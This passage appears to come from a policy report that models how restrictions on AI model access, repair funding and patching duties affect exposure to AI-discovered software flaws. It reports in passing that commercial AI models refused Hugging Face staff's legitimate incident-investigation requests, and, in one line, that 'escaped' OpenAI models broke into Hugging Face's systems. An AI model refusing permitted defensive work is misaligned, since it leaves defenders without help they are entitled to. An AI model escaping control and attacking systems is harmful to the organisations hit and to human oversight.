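|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Six-month delay | 700 | 4,900 |
| Repair doubled to 100 a month | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 400 | 800 |

Either measure alone roughly halves the exposure, and together they cut it by 92 percent. Faster repair lets defenders fix more flaws during the delay and clear the rest sooner afterwards. Each additional month of delay prevents less exposure than the one before. At 50 repairs a month, the first month prevents 975 flaw-months of exposure and the sixth prevents 725.

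The repair rate is fairly close to the rate in one real case. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 of them to maintainers, who had patched 75. That was about six weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so maintainers patched roughly 50 flaws a month, or fewer if the scanning began before the announcement. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

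### When a restriction slows repair

The calculation so far assumes that a restriction affects only attackers. If it also keeps the model from people who repair software, they fix fewer flaws during the delay. If repair falls by half for the six months and then recovers, defenders fix 150 flaws instead of 300, and exposure is 7,225 flaw-months. If repair stops completely, 1,000 flaws remain when attackers arrive, and exposure is 10,000 flaw-months, the same as with no delay.

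Much of the effect of staged access therefore depends on who gets it. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Few software makers have engineers comparable to Mozilla's, so others would gain less. For those that do, staged access can speed up repairs while delaying attackers.

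Hugging Face had the opposite experience in July, when OpenAI's escaped models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital, the staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. The refusals came from company policy, not a government order, though new legal duties could make them more common.

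Limits on model access can also compete with fixing flaws for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping AI from bad actors leads to a failure to strengthen defences. The American record is mixed, since the June executive order created Gold Eagle alongside the model review but apparently gave Gold Eagle no new budget.

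A restriction on model access becomes harmful if it lasts longer than attackers must wait for an equally good model. The assumptions so far excluded this case, so a delay could be useless but never harmful. Suppose the restriction lasts six months and halves repair throughout, but attackers get an equally good model after two. Exposure is then 10,825, which is worse than with no measure at all. If attackers have a substitute from the start, exposure is 12,775. *Cybersecurity Let’s Not Tie Defenders’ Hands*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), warns that restriction delays attackers at best and leaves defenders at a relative disadvantage at worst. A restriction should therefore end when a comparable open-weight model appears, even if months remain in the planned period.

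### What the calculation leaves out

A flaw remains open until operators install the patch. If installation takes 43 days, the median for flaws in CISA's catalogue, every flaw stays exposed for another 1.4 months. Without a delay, that adds about 1,400 flaw-months to the 10,000. With both a delay and doubled repair, it adds only about 670, because operators install some patches before attackers arrive. The total still rises from 800 to about 1,470, and installation accounts for almost half of it. Cutting installation time to 14 days would lower the total to about 1,000.

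*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) puts much more weight on how quickly operators install patches. It combines older data on how long makers took to write patches, operators to install them and attackers to develop exploits. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, the share of systems that attackers could exploit peaked at 41 percent after 55 days and was still 8.5 percent after a year. Eliminating the wait for a patch barely changed that share, but making installation five times faster helped a great deal, even if attackers had exploits immediately.

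The two results differ because the delays occur at different stages. In the invented example, patching a flaw takes ten months on average because the AI search has created a queue. In the older data, 78 percent of patches existed before the flaw became public, so writing them was rarely the obstacle. Lohn and Jackson also assumed an average installation time of 144 days, which would add about 4,700 flaw-months to the example. A government should probably find out where the delays are before deciding what to speed up.

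The calculation also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. If they add 30 a month that AI can find, 50 repairs a month shrink the backlog by only 20. Exposure before the backlog clears is then 25,000 flaw-months. A six-month delay cuts it to 19,360, while doubling the repair rate cuts it to about 7,100. If new flaws arrive as fast as defenders fix them, the backlog never clears and a delay only postpones the problem. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) draws the same distinction between a stock of flaws that AI can eventually exhaust and one that programmers keep adding to.

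Some flaws are also far more dangerous than others, which can make a short delay look better. If 100 of the 1,000 flaws are severe and defenders fix those first, they finish the severe ones in two months. A two-month delay then removes all exposure to the severe flaws, although 900 lesser ones remain. This works only if defenders know which flaws are severe. Faghani assumes that a flood of reports makes people worse at sorting them, so they deal with trivial flaws before urgent ones.

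Flaw-months also count every day of exposure equally, although attacks may become more frequent as attackers copy one another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this by having each active attacker attract more. In the model, the expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare repair capacity. Spare repair capacity is the rate at which defenders can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

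If attackers outpace either rate, a few flaws that go unfixed for a very long time push the average to infinity. Real attackers are limited in number, so this is a warning about neglected flaws rather than a forecast. In a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite. Cosandal and colleagues also found that AI can leave defenders worse off even if it improves attack and defence by the same proportion. In their example, defenders kept up with patching but fell behind in finding flaws, so paying only for repair would not solve the problem.

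The number of repairs also varies from month to month, rather than staying at 50. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) notes that in large systems, flaws and repairs come in bursts and a few cases take extremely long. It is harder for a volunteer to handle 300 reports in one month and none in the next than 150 in each.

The damage from an open flaw depends on how far an intruder can get. Segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part doesn't easily spread, limits damage without fixing the flaw. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had made the discovery of flaws eight times faster, and writes that segmentation can reduce the spread of attacks more than faster repair does. But in the main published comparison, repair did better. On an index of overall risk, where lower is better, doubled repair capacity scored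 0.657, segmentation 0.828, and the two together 0.623. Because the data were synthetic, the result supports combining the measures but is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be.

### The measures side by side

| | Access restrictions | Testing mandates | Public funding | Repair duties on makers | Installation duties on operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Hours for a ban on a closed model | Years for a new law | Months | About three years for the CRA | Six months for CISA's directive, years for NIS2 |
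| Who pays | Developers, and defenders without access | Makers and operators | Taxpayers | Makers, then customers | Operators, or taxpayers for public bodies |
| Agency staff needed | Few to issue a ban, many experts to evaluate models | Inspectors who can judge a search | Engineers who can choose projects and check results | Product regulators and incident teams | Supervisors for thousands of organisations |
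| Reach across borders | Worldwide for a domestic closed model, none for foreign or downloaded ones | Foreign makers that sell in the market | Everyone who uses the repaired code | Foreign makers that sell in the market | Mostly domestic |
| Reversibility | Weeks for a ban, impossible after weights are public | Slow | Easy to stop, but projects lose staff | Slow | Quick for a directive, slow for a law |
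| Strength of evidence | Weak: one head start, no comparison group | Weak: many flaws found, few data on repair | Weak: small pilots without comparison groups | Moderate for publicity, none yet for the CRA | Mixed: one American rule seems to work, others don't |
| Typical failure | Attackers switch models while defenders wait | A longer list of flaws that nobody fixes | The money ends, or goes to projects that need it least | Vague deadlines, and old products left out | Paperwork, or systems that nobody can patch |

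Governments can restrict a closed model faster than they can apply any other measure, which makes restriction tempting in an emergency. According to CEPA, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum in June without technical details of the alleged flaw, while the White House called its bans "a last resort". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a letter that let listed companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again two weeks after the ban. That is a fairly quick reversal for a government, but at the invented rate, two weeks is enough time for about 25 repairs.

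Public funding has the widest reach, because anyone can install a repaired version of Unpacker. This matters to countries without strong AI companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes these middle powers as locked out of the latest models and facing a choice between aligning with the United States or China and coordinating among themselves. They can pay for repairs to code they share even though they can't overturn an American export order.

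Nearly every measure depends on officials with scarce technical skills. A ban needs few of them only if nobody checks whether it was justified. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*, a commentary from a conservative Washington think tank, calls for more staff, technical depth and authority at CAISI. It also recommends giving operators of critical infrastructure faster access to models like Mythos. If CAISI and CISA hire from the same small pool, a larger review programme could leave fewer people to help with patches.

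### What each position assumes

ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, wants stronger security everywhere and no new controls on AI systems. Daniel Castro of ITIF says "the only solution is for American companies to use AI capabilities for cyber-defense". *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, April 2026) proposes shared test environments and a one-time $500 million matching credit programme. The programme would fund the use of advanced models to find and deal with flaws in critical or widely used systems. Cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, so the programme would pay for itself if it prevented a few percent of one year's losses.

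This position assumes that a restriction barely delays attackers and that more use of AI leads to more repairs. If attackers get the model almost at once, D is close to zero and only N and r matter, so ITIF would be right to concentrate on defence. The second assumption is weaker, because credits for AI models fund the search for flaws more readily than the maintainer's time. The 530 reports led to 75 patches, which suggests that searching was not the bottleneck. Kertai and Castro include mitigation in the programme, so it could work if enough of the money reached people who write and check patches.

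Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, writing in CyberScoop, agree that defence is the only long-term solution, but they want government to lead it. AI companies have some reasons to help, such as good publicity and the safety of software they use, but they mainly want to limit their liability. They also can't coordinate repairs at understaffed utilities whose systems must run all day. Ji and Lohn want leaders to measure their exposure, test systems under attack and shorten recovery times. They call access controls a "temporary solution" because rivals soon catch up.

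Limits on model access can still be valuable even if they only delay attackers. Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. At 50 repairs a month, a three-month delay reduces exposure from 10,000 flaw-months to 7,225, and an eight-month delay reduces it to 3,600. Ji and Lohn's argument is strongest if governments treat the delay as a substitute for defence. They accuse the US federal government of something close to that, noting that it cut resources at CISA while reacting to one model at a time.

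Others see restrictions as a temporary measure while defences improve. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare staged access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but cures nothing. They want governments to use that time to choose which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and get the tools to them. They admit that the delay holds back useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They aptly draw a comparison with China's zero-Covid policy, whose lockdowns kept infections low for two years but ended when too few vulnerable people had effective vaccines.

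Leicht and Phillips-Robins come close to this view. They want voluntary reviews by CAISI, prepared tests for open-weight models, and more technical staff, so that officials have better choices than banning a model or accepting it. They warn that improvised bans are based on little evidence, and that a developer that fears a ban may hide what its next model can do. They also think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for Mythos, because owners of important software could patch quickly. That seems plausible for Mozilla and the most severe flaws, but it is much too optimistic for open-source projects that had patched only 75 serious flaws in six weeks.

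The bridge argument therefore assumes that governments will build something during the delay. Its supporters can't guarantee this, and a restriction takes officials much less effort than a repair programme. A fixed end condition would help, since makers and agencies would know how long they have.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) approaches limits differently, by modeling a firm that decides how widely to use AI in its own systems and how much to spend on security. More capable AI makes the firm more productive, but it also makes a break-in more damaging if the AI has broad access to the firm's data and systems without good controls. Some of that damage falls on outsiders. Because the firm ignores their losses, it uses more AI than is good for society.

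In the best case, a regulator sets both a firm's use of AI and its security spending. In the second-best case, the regulator can limit only AI use, and has to limit it more strictly because the firm still spends too little on security. Choi gives the example of a financial firm, with AI use measured in arbitrary units. The firm would choose 4 if there were no cyber risk, and 1.84 once it considers its own losses. A regulator that can limit only use would choose 0.26. With the same numbers, Choi's formula for a regulator that controls both gives 0.53, about twice as much.

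In this model, limits on use are second best because they make up for security that the regulator can't control. But the best policy also cuts the firm's use of AI by about 70 percent, so the model doesn't support leaving use unrestricted. The model also assumes that someone can direct a firm's security well, which is the hard part of NIS2 and every other duty on operators.

Choi's result applies only loosely to access restrictions, because the model has a passive attacker and doesn't cover who may use AI to attack. By analogy, a government that can't get flaws fixed will rely more on limits on model access. Choi's advice on security rules is more directly useful. Rules that require measures to contain a break-in, such as segmentation or giving each program only the access it needs, reduce the damage more reliably than an order to spend more on security.

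### A sequence for a newly capable model

Before a release, the developer and an agency such as CAISI could test the new model against the best open-weight models, giving them all equally good tools. If the results are similar, a restriction would mostly hinder defenders, and the developer should release the model normally. If the new model is clearly better, staged access makes sense, with published reasons. The restrictions should end by a set date, or sooner if attackers get a comparable model or defenders fix the severe flaws.

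Makers and maintainers of widely shared code should come first, because one patch from them protects many operators. Ee and Kraprayoon would also favour companies that serve many customers, such as cloud providers, and services whose failure does immediate harm, such as water and energy. Funding for repairs has to start in the first week. Anthropic's scan found 23,019 possible flaws but only 1,587 confirmed serious ones, so trained people should check the findings and draft fixes before a report reaches a volunteer like Unpacker's maintainer.

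Makers could then release patches on dates that operators know in advance, starting with those for severe flaws. Operators of exposed systems would get short deadlines, and those that can't patch in time would disconnect or isolate their systems. CSIS recommends patching the key flaws first and then deploying AI defences that constantly watch for attacks. Tools for hospitals need testing before they are used on live systems. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American programme of more than $40 million that is building automated repair tools for hospitals. One team is making a digital copy of a whole hospital network to test them on.

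While this work goes on, access would widen to smaller security companies, researchers and allied countries, and finally to everyone. Testing mandates and duties on software makers take too long to introduce in response to a particular model, so governments need them in force beforehand. Regulators could still use what the new model finds to update the standard for an adequate search.

This sequence could fail at the first step if the tests miss what the model can do or if someone steals the model. It could also fail because of the patches, since each one shows attackers where the flaw was, and operators then have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In the worst case, the 43-day wait adds its full 1,400 flaw-months despite the delay, so operators need to prepare before the first patches come out.

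The tools may also never reach the organisations that need them most. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says many defenders lack the money, expertise, incentives or trust to use AI for defence. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, schools, hospitals and utilities outside the early-access programmes are likely to move to services run by a few trusted companies. That could help the invented hospital, since its supplier would install each patch. But a mistake at one of those companies would affect thousands of customers at once.

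The next model may arrive before defenders have fixed the flaws exposed by the last one. If each model exposes another 1,000 flaws and a new one comes out every six months, defenders have to fix about 167 a month to keep up. If they fix only 50 a month, the backlog grows by 700 with each release, and a delay of a few months will not clear it.
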